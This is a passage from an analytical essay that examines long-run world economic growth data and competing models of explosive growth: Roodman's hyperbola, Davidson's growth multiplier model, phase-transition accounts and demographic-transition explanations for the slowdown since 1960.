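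De Long's series ends in 2000, so Roodman ended his own there too for a fair comparison. Switching to De Long's figures moved the median explosion date from 2031 to 2022. Adding the data from 2000 to 2019 to Roodman's series, with the same method and sources, moved the date from 2031 to 2047, a larger change than came from shifting the old figures or switching to De Long's.

Results vary more when forecasters use only part of the record. In *Historical economic growth trends*, AI Impacts extrapolated from different periods in De Long's series. Growth between about 1 and 500 CE implied infinite output at some time between 1700 and 2000, growth between 500 and 1000 implied it around 2100, and growth between 1300 and 1950 implied it in the late twentieth century.

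Davidson still predicted explosive growth by 2100 after dropping all data before 1300, but not after dropping all data before 1600. In another test, he kept all the data but gave older figures less weight because he considered them less informative about the present economy. A figure for 1820 counted about half as much as one for 2000, and a figure for 3000 BCE about a quarter as much. With this weighting, his variant of Roodman's model predicted explosive growth around 2090. The forecast therefore depends little on the first 11,000 years of the series but a good deal on the three centuries after 1300, a period that includes plague, interpolated incomes and a change of source.

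So the date is fairly stable, but that doesn't show that growth followed the curve. Roodman's two shifts move all the old figures in the same direction, by amounts that change gradually with time, which leaves the pattern of growth largely intact. The test doesn't cover the damaging kind of error, in which the figure for 1 CE is too low while those for neighbouring dates are about right, as in Christiano's example.

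A hyperbola also gives an explosion date when the underlying history contains no steady acceleration. Suppose output grew at a constant 0.047% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1700 and a constant 2.3% a year from 1820 to 2019, which are the average rates for those periods in Roodman's series. The growth rate in this hypothetical history rises only once, between 1700 and 1820. Yet a hyperbolic curve that matches both rates at the typical output of each period has a scale effect of about 0.7 and, starting from actual output in 2019, explodes in the early 2030s. Any series with a long slow stretch followed by a short fast one will give a similar result, which is why large errors within the slow stretch barely affect the date.

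Roodman's main test compared the hyperbolic model with growth at a single constant rate since 10,000 BCE. It decisively rejected the constant rate, but nobody in the debate defends one. The test needed to compare the hyperbolic model with a small number of jumps, which statistical tests could in principle distinguish from steady acceleration.

### A few jumps instead of one curve

Garfinkel proposed that the Industrial Revolution was a "phase transition", in which a barrier to growth fell or a new feedback began, and the economy moved fairly quickly from slow growth to fast. He thought this fitted the evidence at least as well as a hyperbola. When he fitted an equation like Kremer's to population figures up to 1700, the range for the scale effect ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. Zero, which means exponential growth, is well inside that range, and Roodman's 0.55 is only just outside it. Without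 the industrial period, the figures give little basis for choosing between the two theories.

The best-known quantitative account of growth as a series of distinct phases is Hanson's *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998, revised 2000). Hanson took De Long's series, substituted different estimates of prehistoric population, and extended it back two million years. He found that three exponential growth modes, which he called hunting, farming and industry, described the series well. World output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each mode, and about a hundred times faster than in the mode before.

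A new growth mode can start long before it shows up in world output. In an economy where farming grows by 0.05% a year and a small industrial sector by 3%, total output grows by about 0.35% a year when industry makes up a tenth of it, 1.5% when industry makes up half, and 2.7% when it makes up nine tenths. Industry takes about 150 years to go from one tenth to nine tenths of output, and total growth speeds up every year of that period although each sector's growth rate stays constant. In Hanson's preferred combination, the change to industry was smoother than the change to farming because industry complemented farming, whereas farming had replaced hunting.

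The rising growth rates between 1700 and 1900 are hard to interpret. Davidson accepted that they could be part of a single slow jump, even though they look like gradual acceleration.

Christiano thought the theory of jumps gets too much credit for fitting the record, because a model with several growth rates and switching dates has more adjustable parameters than Roodman's and should fit better even if it is wrong. He also argued that a simple series of three exponentials fits the data after 1500 very badly, and those are the data Garfinkel trusts most. Garfinkel answered that a transition between two kinds of economy need not look like two clean exponentials, and that American crops such as potatoes and maize had boosted population in the same centuries. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any path from slow to fast growth would then count as a transition.

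Garfinkel had defined the hyperbolic hypothesis as growth roughly proportional to the size of the economy, which means a scale effect of 1. Roodman's main reply, in the same discussion, was that any scale effect above 0 sends the curve to infinity at a finite date, and that his own estimate was 0.55. Evidence against a scale effect of 1 is therefore not evidence against an explosion, and forecasters need to know whether the effect exceeds 0.

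Garfinkel called this a completely valid criticism. He had begun by testing for a value of 1, then changed parts of the essay to test for any value above 0, and admitted that the mixture might mislead readers. His regression up to 1700 does address Roodman's question, but the data are inconclusive.

Roodman also asked for an explicit statistical model. He argued that anyone can draw a curve through the data and call the remaining gaps noise, so a claim that one pattern fits better means little until its author says what kind of noise to expect. On this he was ahead of his critics, but his own model fell short by that standard because its errors come in runs. Davidson counted the model's failure to predict the speed of growth around the Industrial Revolution as evidence for a jump. Roodman conceded that accelerations "may be best seen as episodic", but he had not found a simple theory of why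 the episodes happen. Taken literally, Hanson's sum of exponentials implies that every economic revolution was already under way two million years ago, on a scale too small to notice.

### Evidence from outside the series

The world totals can't settle the question, so evidence that doesn't depend on them deserves more weight. The best such evidence for the link between population and ideas is Kremer's finding that, among five isolated regions, the larger ones had more advanced technology by 1500. But Davidson noted that Eurasia seems to have started with more plants and animals suitable for farming than Australia, which may by itself explain why Australia lagged. Larger land masses tend to have more such species, so the same ranking could appear even if population had no effect on invention. Five regions are too few to separate the two explanations.

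Following each region through time would be a stronger test, but Roodman decided that the data were too thin. McEvedy and Jones give figures for only seven dates in the Americas before contact with Europe. Eurasia makes up so much of the world total that studying it alone would change little.

Larger populations left more charcoal, bone and other remains, so some researchers use the number of radiocarbon-dated archaeological finds to track population. Garfinkel gathered several such studies, which suggest that farming brought separate bursts of population growth in different regions. Roodman called this his favourite part of Garfinkel's essay. Christiano found the evidence less convincing, because people who take up farming also change what they leave behind, and because a noisy hyperbolic process would also produce bursts. Garfinkel put the chance that these data are useless for the question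 at about one in three.

He had also used genetic estimates of past population, but stopped using them after a commenter explained that genetic diversity reflects how many people left descendants. If one tribe with better farming wipes out another and takes its land, total population may rise while the genetic estimate falls.

The record is much better for England, where wage records go back to the thirteenth century. Wages alone can mislead, because they rose whenever plague made workers scarce. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) separated such swings from changes in productivity, which is output for given amounts of labour, land and capital. They found no productivity growth before 1600, average growth of 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860.

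The last column gives a rough comparison with the hyperbolic curve that has an explosion date of 2047. It shows the productivity growth the curve implies under Kremer's simple model, in which productivity grows a third as fast as output if land accounts for a third of output.

| Period | English productivity growth per decade, from Bouscasse and colleagues | World productivity growth per decade implied by the curve |
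|---|---|---|
| 1250–1600 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1600–1800 | 2% | 1.8% |
| 1810–1860 | 5% | 2.9% |

The curve implies that productivity should have risen by about 40% between 1250 and 1600. In England it did not rise at all over that period, then began to grow rather abruptly. This favours a jump over steady acceleration, and the English evidence is better than any in the world series. But England was a small part of the world, and productivity may have been rising elsewhere. The simple model is also unreliable by the nineteenth century, when incomes were rising well above subsistence.

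Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the faster output growth during the Industrial Revolution to the falling importance of land, and a smaller part to faster productivity growth. An economy that depends less on a fixed amount of land gets more output from extra workers and machines. A single equation with fixed parameters leaves out this change.

Economists have dated the start of growth very differently depending on what they measured. Slides from 2022 list some of these dates: real wages show no trend before 1800, city growth in different countries began to diverge after 1500, and one reconstruction of English income per person shows it rising from 1270. None of these series measures quite the same thing as gross world product.

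Over the last few centuries, productivity may not have grown exponentially even between jumps. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that it rises by a constant amount each year, so its percentage growth rate slowly falls until the yearly amount increases. He dated such increases to around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, again found that constant amounts fit the data better than constant percentages across countries and periods. If they are right, growth has accelerated only at occasional breaks.

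Most economic historians also favour a break rather than steady acceleration, according to Garfinkel. He stressed that the Industrial Revolution began in Britain, while China, with about thirty times as many people and similarly advanced technology, made little progress in that period. This is hard to explain if population drives innovation, as Kremer's theory holds. A partial defence is that ideas cross borders, so the relevant population is everyone in contact, but this does not explain why the new machines came from such a small part of that population.

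Garfinkel listed other differences between the periods. Before coal, nearly all energy came from plants, as food, fodder or firewood, which limited how much each person could use. Much of China's growth between 200 and 1800 seems to have come from new crops, reclaimed land and larger markets, and little from better machines. He illustrated his doubts with a thought experiment that he admitted was slightly unfair. If the world of 10,000 BCE had held as many people as the world of 2020, a version of Kremer's theory implies that its hunter-gatherers would soon have out-innovated modern economies.

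Roodman replied that economists use "technology" for anything that lets a society get more from its resources, including laws and customs, and that larger populations may experiment with more of these. Low growth in early GWP need not mean that innovation was stagnant. Anton Howes, an economic historian who joined the discussion, noted that even an astonishing improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have affected total output, because most of the economy was farming. Several such improvements could have accumulated before industry was large enough for them to noticeably raise total output.

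On balance, the evidence supports a long-run rise in growth but not a steady one. The English data and the specific circumstances of industrialisation are evidence for a jump, but the theory that more people produce more ideas remains a plausible part of the explanation. Davidson similarly thought it likely that the feedback between people and ideas had played an important role, but that important structural changes had also taken place around the Industrial Revolution.

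### What each reading implies for another acceleration

If growth accelerated smoothly, the next tenfold rise would continue the trend, and forecasters could use the fitted curve to date it. They would then have to explain why growth has lately fallen short of the curve, and whether the feedback behind the acceleration still works. If growth came in jumps, a date taken from the curve would mean little, but another jump would still be possible.

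Hanson's forecast from the jumps was more extreme than Roodman's from the curve. He suggested that if the next mode resembled the earlier ones, it could arrive within a century and double the world economy every two weeks or less. He based the timing on the observation that each mode ended after output had grown a few hundredfold. In Roodman's series, output in 2019 was already about a hundred times its 1820 level, which would leave only a doubling or two before the next mode. But the pattern comes from just two changes of mode, and Hanson writes in his abstract that it only "weakly suggests" the forecast.

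Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, used Hanson's paper to argue that the choice between the readings matters less than it seems. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, he wrote that even if the data ruled out smooth acceleration, a good replacement forecast would still give a good chance of explosive growth this century. He granted that this would weaken his case somewhat, and that there is no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow any particular pattern.

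Garfinkel also thought that two past jumps make the probability of a third greater than 50%. But he was considering a jump at any time in the future, which is a much weaker condition than a jump by 2100. To estimate the probability for this century, a forecaster has to decide how to count the time between jumps, and two ways of doing this came up in the discussion below his essay.

One way to estimate the chance of another jump in growth is to count jumps per year. There have been two in the 12,000 years since 10,000 BCE, one for farming and one for industry, which gives a chance of a little over 1% for any period of 80 years. The other way is to count jumps per doubling of output, on the view that change comes faster in a faster-growing economy. Output has doubled about 15.5 times since 10,000 BCE, so there has been one jump for roughly every eight doublings. At 3% growth, output would double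 another 3.4 times in 80 years, which gives about a 35% chance of a jump.

Both calculations use the same two events, so the gap between 1% and 35% comes entirely from how they measure time. Measuring it in doublings already assumes part of what the hyperbolic model claims, that a larger economy reaches its next acceleration sooner. Better figures for before 1800 could help justify that assumption, but the existing ones are too uncertain.

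## Slower growth since 1960 and the statistical corrections for it

World output has grown more slowly since 1960 than Roodman's model implies, and the figures for this period are much better than those for ancient output, which nobody can check. Davidson built a second model to see how much this slower growth should delay the forecast. His median date for the start of explosive growth was 2093, compared with 2043 in Roodman's model. Most of the 50-year difference arises because Davidson's model starts from the world economy's actual growth rate.

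### Predicting each observation from earlier ones

To test whether particular periods broke with the past, Roodman refitted his model for each observation using only earlier figures, since a model fitted to the whole series has already been adjusted to fit those periods. For 1820, he used the data up to 1700, simulated 10,000 paths from 1700 to 1820, and compared them with actual 1820 output of $741 billion. Only about one path in twenty ended higher, which puts the observation at the 95th percentile. He reported results for 14 observations between 1600 and 2019. The oldest observations had too few earlier figures for a reliable fit.

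If the model were right, the 14 percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, with no relation between one and the next. Instead, 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, even though the data behind the 1870 prediction already included the fast growth before 1820. Davidson pointed out that the last four observations (1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019) were all below the 30th.

If the errors were independent, the chance that 14 results would include three in a row above the 90th percentile would be about 1%, and the chance of four in a row below the 30th would be about 6%. These are only rough guides, because a threshold picked after seeing a run can easily make it look striking. But Roodman found the same pattern when he used the fit to all the data. The percentiles climbed through 1820, 1870 and 1913, then fell with each observation from 1960 onwards.

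In rich countries, growth began to lag behind the model earlier. Roodman also fitted his model to French income per person, as a stand-in for the economic frontier. Davidson noted that French growth was surprisingly slow in every observation after 1870.

### Why errors in the same direction matter

The shocks in Roodman's equation are independent, so after a bad decade the expected growth rate immediately returns to the rate the curve implies for an economy of that size. Even several bad decades in a row would not lower the expected rate below the curve.

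The effect on the forecast is large. Davidson found that the model's median for growth in 2019 was 7.1%, about twice the actual rate. The figure is easy to reproduce from the growth rate formula, *s* × *Y*^*B*. With *s* at 0.00015, *B* at 0.55 and *Y* at 73,600 (GWP in billions of dollars), *Y*^*B* is about 475, and multiplying by *s* gives 7.1%. Only the size of the economy enters the calculation, so 60 years of disappointing growth affect the result only by making the economy smaller and slightly changing the fitted values of *s* and *B*. (The smooth curve with an explosion date of 2047 gives a slightly lower 6.5%.)

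Davidson concluded that the model predicts rising growth for two reasons. The first is the hyperbolic mechanism, in which a larger economy grows faster. The second is that growth has recently been below the model's curve, and the model predicts that it will jump back immediately. The second reason is weak because growth has been below the curve for decades.

Treating shocks as independent also makes the range of forecasts too narrow. If output typically misses its expected level by 10% in a decade, independent misses partly cancel over four decades, and the total is typically about 20%. If the cause of the first miss persists, all four misses are in the same direction and the total is about 40%. Davidson therefore thought that Roodman's 80% range for the start of explosive growth, roughly 2034 to 2065, was too narrow at both ends.

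### The record since 2019

Roodman's data end in 2019, so later growth is a fresh test. World output shrank by about 3% in 2020, during the pandemic, rebounded by more than 6% in 2021, and grew by roughly 3.5% a year in 2022 and 2023. The International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) put growth in 2024 at 3.3%. The IMF has since estimated 3.5% for 2025 and projected 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to Global Times' *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026).

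Together these figures give growth of about 3% a year from 2019 to 2026, or 23% in total. Starting from actual output in 2019, the curve with an explosion date of 2047 implies average growth of 7.8% a year, or 69% in total, with the rate reaching 8.7% by 2026. Actual growth came close to the curve's rate only in the rebound of 2021.

The World Bank's forecast for 2026 is lower still, at 2.5%, which would be the weakest growth outside a recession in nearly 20 years (Lichtenberg 2026, *World Bank warns the 2020s are becoming a 'lost decade'*). Both forecasts are far below 8.7%, and some of the gap between them comes from method. The World Bank's headline figure converts national outputs at market exchange rates, so it gives more weight than the IMF's to rich countries, which tend to grow more slowly.

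The shortfall since 2019 is weaker evidence against the model than it looks, because the fitted shocks are large. A typical shock is 10% of output a year, so if 2026 ends this far below the curve, output will be only about one standard deviation below the model's expectation, or roughly at the 15th percentile. That would still be the fifth low result in a row. If the results were independent, the chance of five in a row below the 30th percentile somewhere among 15 observations would be about 2%.

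### How the growth multiplier model works

Davidson wanted a forecast that kept the long-run tendency of growth to rise with output but dropped the sudden return to the curve. He called the result the growth multiplier model. It works as follows:

1. Divide the history of GWP into periods in which output grew by the same factor. Davidson preferred a factor of 1.6, so each period ends when output is 60% larger than at its start.
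2. Calculate the average growth rate in each period.
3. Divide each period's growth rate by the rate in the period before. The results are the growth multipliers. A multiplier of 1.5 means that growth sped up by half.
4. Draw one of these multipliers at random, with recent ones more likely to come up, and multiply the latest growth rate by it.
5. Work out how long output takes to grow by the chosen factor at the new rate. This gives the length of the next period.
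6. Add the drawn multiplier to the list and go back to step 4.

Davidson illustrated this with a factor of 2. In his series, output doubled between 1977 and 2000 and again between 2000 and 2019, growing 1.19 times as fast in the later period, so 1.19 is one of the multipliers in the list. If the latest growth rate is 4% and the first multiplier drawn is 1.25, growth rises to 5% and output doubles in 14 years. If the next is 1.19, growth rises to just under 6% and output doubles again in 12 years.

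Over the whole series, growth sped up by about 40% on average each time output doubled. This is close to the 46% implied by Roodman's estimated exponent of 0.55 (2^0.55 ≈ 1.46). The models therefore give broadly similar estimates of how strongly growth tends to rise with output, but they start from different growth rates.

The table compares the forecasts when Davidson used his preferred settings, a factor of 1.6 and a discount of 0.9 on older data.

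| Chance that explosive growth has begun | Roodman's model | Growth multiplier model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2034 | 2036 |
| 50% | 2043 | 2093 |
| 70% | 2050 | 2200 |
| 90% | 2065 | never |

Explosive growth never happens in about 15% of the growth multiplier model's simulated futures. Davidson wrote that he did not take the precise numbers seriously "at all". He concluded more generally that the median date for explosive growth moves several decades later, and that explosive growth by 2050 and no explosive growth within a century both remain real possibilities.

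The date for a 10% chance of explosive growth hardly changes because a couple of large draws are enough. In Roodman's series, growth averaged 0.19% a year between 1500 and 1700 and 0.52% between 1700 and 1820, a multiplier of about 2.7. Two draws of that size would take growth from 3.6% to 26% in about five years. But simulations in which this happened right after 2019 have already proved wrong. Davidson said in 2021 that anyone who expected growth to stay at 1–3% for another decade should lower the model's probabilities for 2100. More than half of that decade has now passed, with growth averaging about 3%, so his early dates in particular should be later.

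### How much the starting rate explains

The starting rate matters so much because, on a smooth hyperbolic curve, the time left before the explosion is 1 / (*B* × growth rate). The wait for explosive growth is the time left at today's growth rate minus the time left at 30%. With *B* at 0.55, 61 years are left at 3% growth and 6 years at 30%, so the wait is 55 years.

| Growth at the start | Years until growth reaches 30% | Date, starting from 2019 |
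|---|---|---|
| 7.1% | 20 | 2039 |
| 3.6% | 44 | 2063 |
| 3.0% | 55 | 2074 |
| 2.5% | 67 | 2086 |
| 2.0% | 85 | 2104 |

Halving the starting rate more than doubles the wait, because the early increases in growth are the slowest. Growth takes 30 years to rise from 3% to 6%, 15 years from 6% to 12%, less than 8 from 12% to 24%, and less than 2 from 24% to 30%. Roodman's model starts at 7.1%, so it skips the 30-year rise from 3% to 6%.

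The growth multiplier model changes the growth rate in steps, so growth takes somewhat longer to pass 30% than in the smooth calculation. If growth starts at 3% and is multiplied by 1.6^0.55, or about 1.3, each time output rises by 60%, it takes 64 years to pass 30%. Together, the smooth and stepped calculations give a date between 2074 and 2083, without Davidson's random draws or discounting.

At a starting rate of 3%, the lower start accounts for about 35 of the 50 years between the two models' medians. It accounts for only about 25 years at a starting rate of 3.6%, which is roughly how fast world output grew each year in the 2010s. Davidson's median without any discount was 2084, later than the 2063 that the smooth calculation gives for 3.6%.

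Random draws help explain the gap. At 3.6% growth, output takes 13 years to rise by 60%. A draw that halves growth lengthens the next period to 26 years, while one that doubles growth shortens it only to 7, so the bad draw adds about twice as many years as the good one removes.

The projected explosion date also keeps getting later. Starting the smooth curve at 3% growth in 2026 gives 2081 instead of 2074, because growth has not increased over the past seven years. Roodman's date similarly moved later when he added the data for 2000–2019.

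### How much weight old data should get

Davidson discounts older data by a fixed factor for each halving of output. With a factor of 0.9, a multiplier from when the economy was half as large gets 90% as much weight as a current one, and a multiplier from when it was a quarter as large gets 81%.

Davidson estimated that a discount of 0.9 delays the median date by about 10 years, a discount of 0.8 by 46 years and a discount of 0.7 by 190 years. These estimates use periods in which output grows by a factor of 1.6. The effect is smaller with a factor of 2, as the last column of the table shows.

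| Discount | Weight of 1940, compared with 2000 | Weight of 1820, compared with 2000 | Median date, factor 1.6 | Median date, factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 2084 | 2071 |
| 0.95 | 86% | 74% | 2088 | 2072 |
| 0.9 | 73% | 53% | 2093 | 2075 |
| 0.85 | 61% | 38% | 2105 | 2081 |
| 0.8 | 51% | 26% | 2130 | 2090 |
| 0.7 | 34% | 12% | 2274 | 2105 |

(The weights for 0.7 follow from Davidson's rule. He lists 22% and 5%, which would be right for a discount of 0.6, so his dates for the steepest discounts may carry the wrong labels.)

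Davidson called discounts of 0.8 or lower unreasonable because they "place overwhelming importance on the last 50 years" in a forecast that covers a much longer time. This seems exaggerated for 0.8. Output has doubled about twice in the last 50 years, and the two most recent doublings get about a quarter of the total weight at Davidson's preferred discount of 0.9, a little over a third at 0.8, and about half at 0.7.

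His principle is also open to question, because a long forecast doesn't always need a long record. Old data are useful only if the process that produced them is still at work. If growth used to accelerate because extra output led to extra people, and extra output no longer has that effect, then the old data deserve little weight however far ahead the forecast reaches. Davidson believed that this link had broken, and he said that the growth multiplier model didn't account for the break. Discounting old data steeply would be a crude way to account for it.

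On the other hand, two doublings are very little data. With a steep discount, the forecast depends heavily on whether growth happened to rise or fall in the last few decades, which depends on how Davidson divides them into periods. With a factor of 2, the latest multiplier is 1.19, an acceleration. Shorter periods show the slowdown after 2010 more clearly, and a steep discount gives it more weight. This is probably why a discount of 0.7 delays the median by 34 years with a factor of 2 but by 190 years with a factor of 1.6. So there is a good case against 0.7, but a much weaker one against 0.8.

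The choice of factor matters even at a discount of 0.9. Davidson's table gives a median of 2075 for a factor of 2, 2093 for 1.6 and 2108 for 1.3, although he described the results as not very sensitive to the factor, with dates changing by less than ten years. He had sensible reasons for distrusting factors below 1.5. Some ancient figures are so far apart that output grows by half from one to the next, so they contain no information about shorter periods. Short modern periods include booms and recessions that soon cancel out.

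Leaving out old data has a stronger effect than most of these discounts. When Davidson used only data from 1800 onwards, the growth multiplier model's median moved to 2302. Roodman's model gave 2213 with the same data and a scale effect of only 0.03, which means the growth rate rises by about 2% of its previous value each time output doubles. Davidson warned that Roodman's model fits such short series badly. Still, the last two centuries alone show almost none of the acceleration the forecast depends on.

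### What the data fixed and what Davidson chose

Growth is about half of what Roodman's model implies, or less, and has been below the model's median for decades. The data can't show how long this shortfall will last. In Roodman's model it disappears at once, and in Davidson's it never fades by itself, because every later growth rate is a multiple of the current one. Davidson thought the correct answer was between these two, which would make Roodman's dates too early and his own too late, but he did not build an intermediate model.

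An intermediate model would need to specify what fraction of the shortfall carries over from one decade to the next. If half does, an eighth is left after 30 years and growth soon returns to the curve, whereas if nine tenths does, almost three quarters is left. Slower growth over the 60 years since 1960 suggests a high fraction, but this is a single episode. Roodman pointed out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. This is reason to expect some recovery, but it may not come soon, because the slow growth of the first millennium CE lasted far longer than the time left before 2100.

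Davidson also chose to measure changes in growth as ratios. A rise in growth from 0.03% to 0.3% is a tenfold increase, but a difference of only 0.27 percentage points. Applied to an economy growing at 3%, the ratio would raise growth to 30%, while the difference would raise it to 3.27%. Davidson acknowledged that using differences would make explosive growth arrive much later. He chose ratios because in Roodman's equation, growth is multiplied by the same number each time output rises by a given factor. This is a reasonable way to correct Roodman's model, but the growth multiplier model is not independent evidence for hyperbolic growth, because it assumes the most important part of the hyperbola.

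Davidson also chose to add each drawn multiplier back to the list, which he expected to be controversial. He reasoned that if growth slowed for five periods in a row, a forecaster would come to expect more of the same, so a simulated future should work that way too. Without this step, the median barely changes, from 2093 to 2090. But the date for a 70% chance moves from 2200 to 2147, and the chance that explosive growth never happens drops from about 15% to zero. The 15% therefore depends on this rule as well as on the historical multipliers.

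Davidson regarded a discount of 0.85 as reasonable, though he preferred 0.9 or 0.95 for long-range forecasts. With his preferred factor of 1.6, the model's median date for explosive growth is 2093 at a discount of 0.9 and 2105 at 0.85. He chose the discount by judgement, and lowering it from 0.9 to 0.85 is enough to move the model's probability of explosive growth by 2100 from above 50% to below it.

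## The demographic transition as a reason to lower the forecast

Neither Roodman's model nor the growth multiplier model explains why growth stopped accelerating. Davidson thought the main cause was the demographic transition, after which extra output made people richer and better educated but did not lead them to have more children. Population was then no longer an accumulable input, which broke the feedback loop between people and ideas.

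Even if population growth does not depend on output, income per person can grow steadily as long as population, and with it the number of researchers, keeps growing at a steady rate. Progress slows if population levels off.

The statistical corrections moved the forecast by decades but kept the idea that growth rises with output. The demographic argument questions whether that still holds. Davidson concluded that forecasters shouldn't trust models built on the loop for the years after about 1880, unless AI closes the loop again. The blogger Scott Alexander had given the same explanation in 2019, before Roodman or Davidson published. He dated the end of the acceleration to about 1960, when world population stopped growing hyperbolically.

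### When births fell

In the leading economies, fertility has fallen since about 1880 even though income per person kept rising. Davidson based this date on figures for Britain, France, the Netherlands and the United States. Frontier income per person stopped accelerating around 1900.

Fertility fell worldwide much later. UN figures cited by Roodman put world fertility at 4.97 births per woman in 1950–55 and 2.47 in 2015–20. A population with low death rates needs about 2.1 to replace itself. Even the high variant of the UN's 2019 projections had population growth slowing from about 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100. The UN's main 2024 projection has world population peaking in the mid-2080s without doubling again this century.

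GWP growth did not slow until some 80 years after 1880, partly because world population growth kept rising until 1968. This happened because death rates outside the leading economies fell before birth rates did. Poorer countries were also catching up with the frontier, which raised GWP growth after frontier growth had levelled off.

The worldwide fall in births came too late to explain the start of the slowdown. A child not born in 1970 would have joined the workforce around 1990, and by then GWP was already below the 30th percentile of the predictions from Roodman's model. Fewer births may have kept growth low since then, but the shortfall of the 1980s must have had another cause, such as the earlier fall in births in frontier economies or lower returns to research.

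### What makes births fall in the models

Economists have built models in which the loop operates and then ends. The best known are the third version of Kremer's model, Jones's *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001) and Oded Galor and David Weil's model (2000). In all of them, growth accelerates at first because a larger population produces more ideas. Parents eventually have fewer children, for reasons that differ between the models.

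In Kremer's model, births rise with income at first and later fall. Jones derived a similar pattern from how people divide their time between producing goods, doing research and raising children. When wages rise a little above subsistence, fewer people die, and people can feed themselves with fewer hours of work, which leaves more time for children. At much higher wages, people choose to work instead of having more children. The birth rate then falls faster than the death rate, which is already low, and population growth slows. Jones set the minimum population growth rate by hand, and that rate determines long-run income growth in his model.

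In Galor and Weil's model, rapid technological change triggers the demographic transition, rather than high income. Rapid change makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and spend more time educating each one. At first this speeds up growth, because educated people innovate more, but population growth eventually falls. From then on, if technology advances too quickly, parents have fewer children, which leaves fewer people to innovate and slows progress again. If it advances too slowly, the reverse happens.

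| Model | What makes births fall | Population in the long run | Income per person in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer, third version | Higher income | Grows steadily | Grows steadily |
| Jones | Higher wages, which draw parents into work | Grows steadily, at a rate Jones chose | Grows steadily, but slows if population growth slows |
| Galor and Weil | Faster technological change, which rewards education | Constant in the main version | Grows steadily even with a constant population |

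The models give similar accounts of the past but different forecasts for a world whose population has stopped growing. Growth then slows in Jones's model but continues as before in Galor and Weil's. Davidson found Galor and Weil's self-correction unconvincing because he trusted the UN's forecast that fertility would keep falling. He also warned against relying too heavily on any of these models, which are complicated and which economists designed to reproduce a history they already knew.

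Jones's model also limits how fast population can grow, because each child takes up a fixed amount of a parent's time. This limit would have ended the acceleration even if parents had never wanted smaller families. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year. The historical loop could therefore never have raised economic growth to 30% a year through population growth alone.

### Why slower population growth slows progress

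Jones's is a semi-endogenous growth model: income per person keeps growing only if the number of researchers keeps growing. If twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas, the long-run rate of technological progress is:

growth of technology = growth in the number of researchers / (1 − *φ*)

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates *φ* at −2.1 for the United States, which makes the denominator 3.1. Technology then grows 1.3% a year if the number of researchers grows 4% a year, but only 0.3% if researcher growth is 1%. With a constant number of researchers, each doubling of technology would take almost nine times as long as the one before.

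A society can offset slower population growth by moving more people into research, but only until it runs out of people to move. Davidson cites a semi-endogenous projection by the economist Peter Kruse-Andersen in which income per person grows by an average of 0.45% a year until 2100, even without accounting for slower population growth.

US history fits poorly with the theory that population growth drives income growth. Roodman pointed out that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Income per person grew at a nearly constant rate throughout. If the theory were right, a fourfold fall in population growth should have had some visible effect on income growth.

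Davidson replied that other changes had hidden the effect of slower population growth. John Fernald and Charles Jones attributed 58% of US growth since 1950 to the rising share of people doing research and 20% to better education, which leaves about a fifth for everything else, including population growth. By another estimate, more than 20% of income growth since 1950 came from a better use of talent, as employers opened jobs to women and people of colour. More countries also joined the frontier and contributed ideas. These explanations are reasonable, and most of the changes can't continue indefinitely. But a theory that can accommodate a fourfold fall in population growth is hard to test with such data. Davidson considered the American record only weak evidence against the theory, and noted that tests comparing growth models often give conflicting results.

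### Fits to population alone

Roodman also fitted his model to world population alone, which gave a median explosion date of 2175, compared with 2047 for GWP. According to Davidson, Roodman's fits to income per person, for the world and for France, still put explosive growth before 2100. So the acceleration looks much weaker in population than in total output, as we would expect if births have stopped responding to income.

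The year 2175 is not a useful population forecast, though, because the model cannot produce the population peak that the UN expects. Roodman also considered the model less suitable for population than for GWP, because it makes population growth depend only on population and leaves out the economy that supports people.

A newer study replaced the explosion with a peak. The physicist Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, found that population growth from 1700 to 2000 closely followed a hyperbola with an explosion date of 2030. Since 2000, population has fallen below that curve. Yakovenko therefore changed the formula to:

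*N* = *C* / √((2030 − *t*)² + 32²)

Here *N* is population, *t* is the year and *C* is a constant of 263 billion. Long before 2030, the 32 has little effect, so the formula is almost the same as the hyperbola. Close to 2030, the 32 keeps the denominator from reaching zero, so population peaks that year at 8.23 billion and then declines as fast as it rose, to just under 6 billion by 2062.

Yakovenko's formula uses a mathematical device that physicists apply to energy levels that approach each other without crossing. It does not model births, and its forecast is already failing. The formula implies population growth of about 0.4% in 2026, about half the actual rate, and UN-based figures put world population at about 8.3 billion, above the predicted maximum. Yakovenko used World Bank data, which run slightly lower, but the difference is unlikely to make a peak in 2030 plausible. One extra parameter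 can easily change a forecast of explosive growth into a forecast of a peak. The timing and height of the peak depend on why people have fewer children.

### Whether losing one link was enough

After the demographic transition, extra output no longer leads to more people, but it still funds more machines and research. The transition could have ended the acceleration in growth only if the feedback through machines and research was too weak to sustain it.

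If output rises by 1%, investment rises with it, so the capital stock eventually grows by 1% too. With a capital exponent of 0.4, the value Davidson used, this adds 0.4% to output. Research spending also rises by 1%, which eventually raises technology, and therefore output, by 1 / (1 − *φ*) per cent. Growth accelerates without any contribution from population if these two effects add up to more than 1%, which happens when *φ* is above −0.67. If *φ* is below that, each round of feedback is weaker than the last and growth settles at a steady rate.

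*φ* here follows Roodman's definition, which measures the yield of a given amount of research spending. It is 1 lower than a *φ* that holds people, capital and education fixed, because better technology also raises output, which pays for more research. Under his definition, the value of 1.2 implied by his preferred fit becomes 0.2, and the American value of −2 becomes −3.

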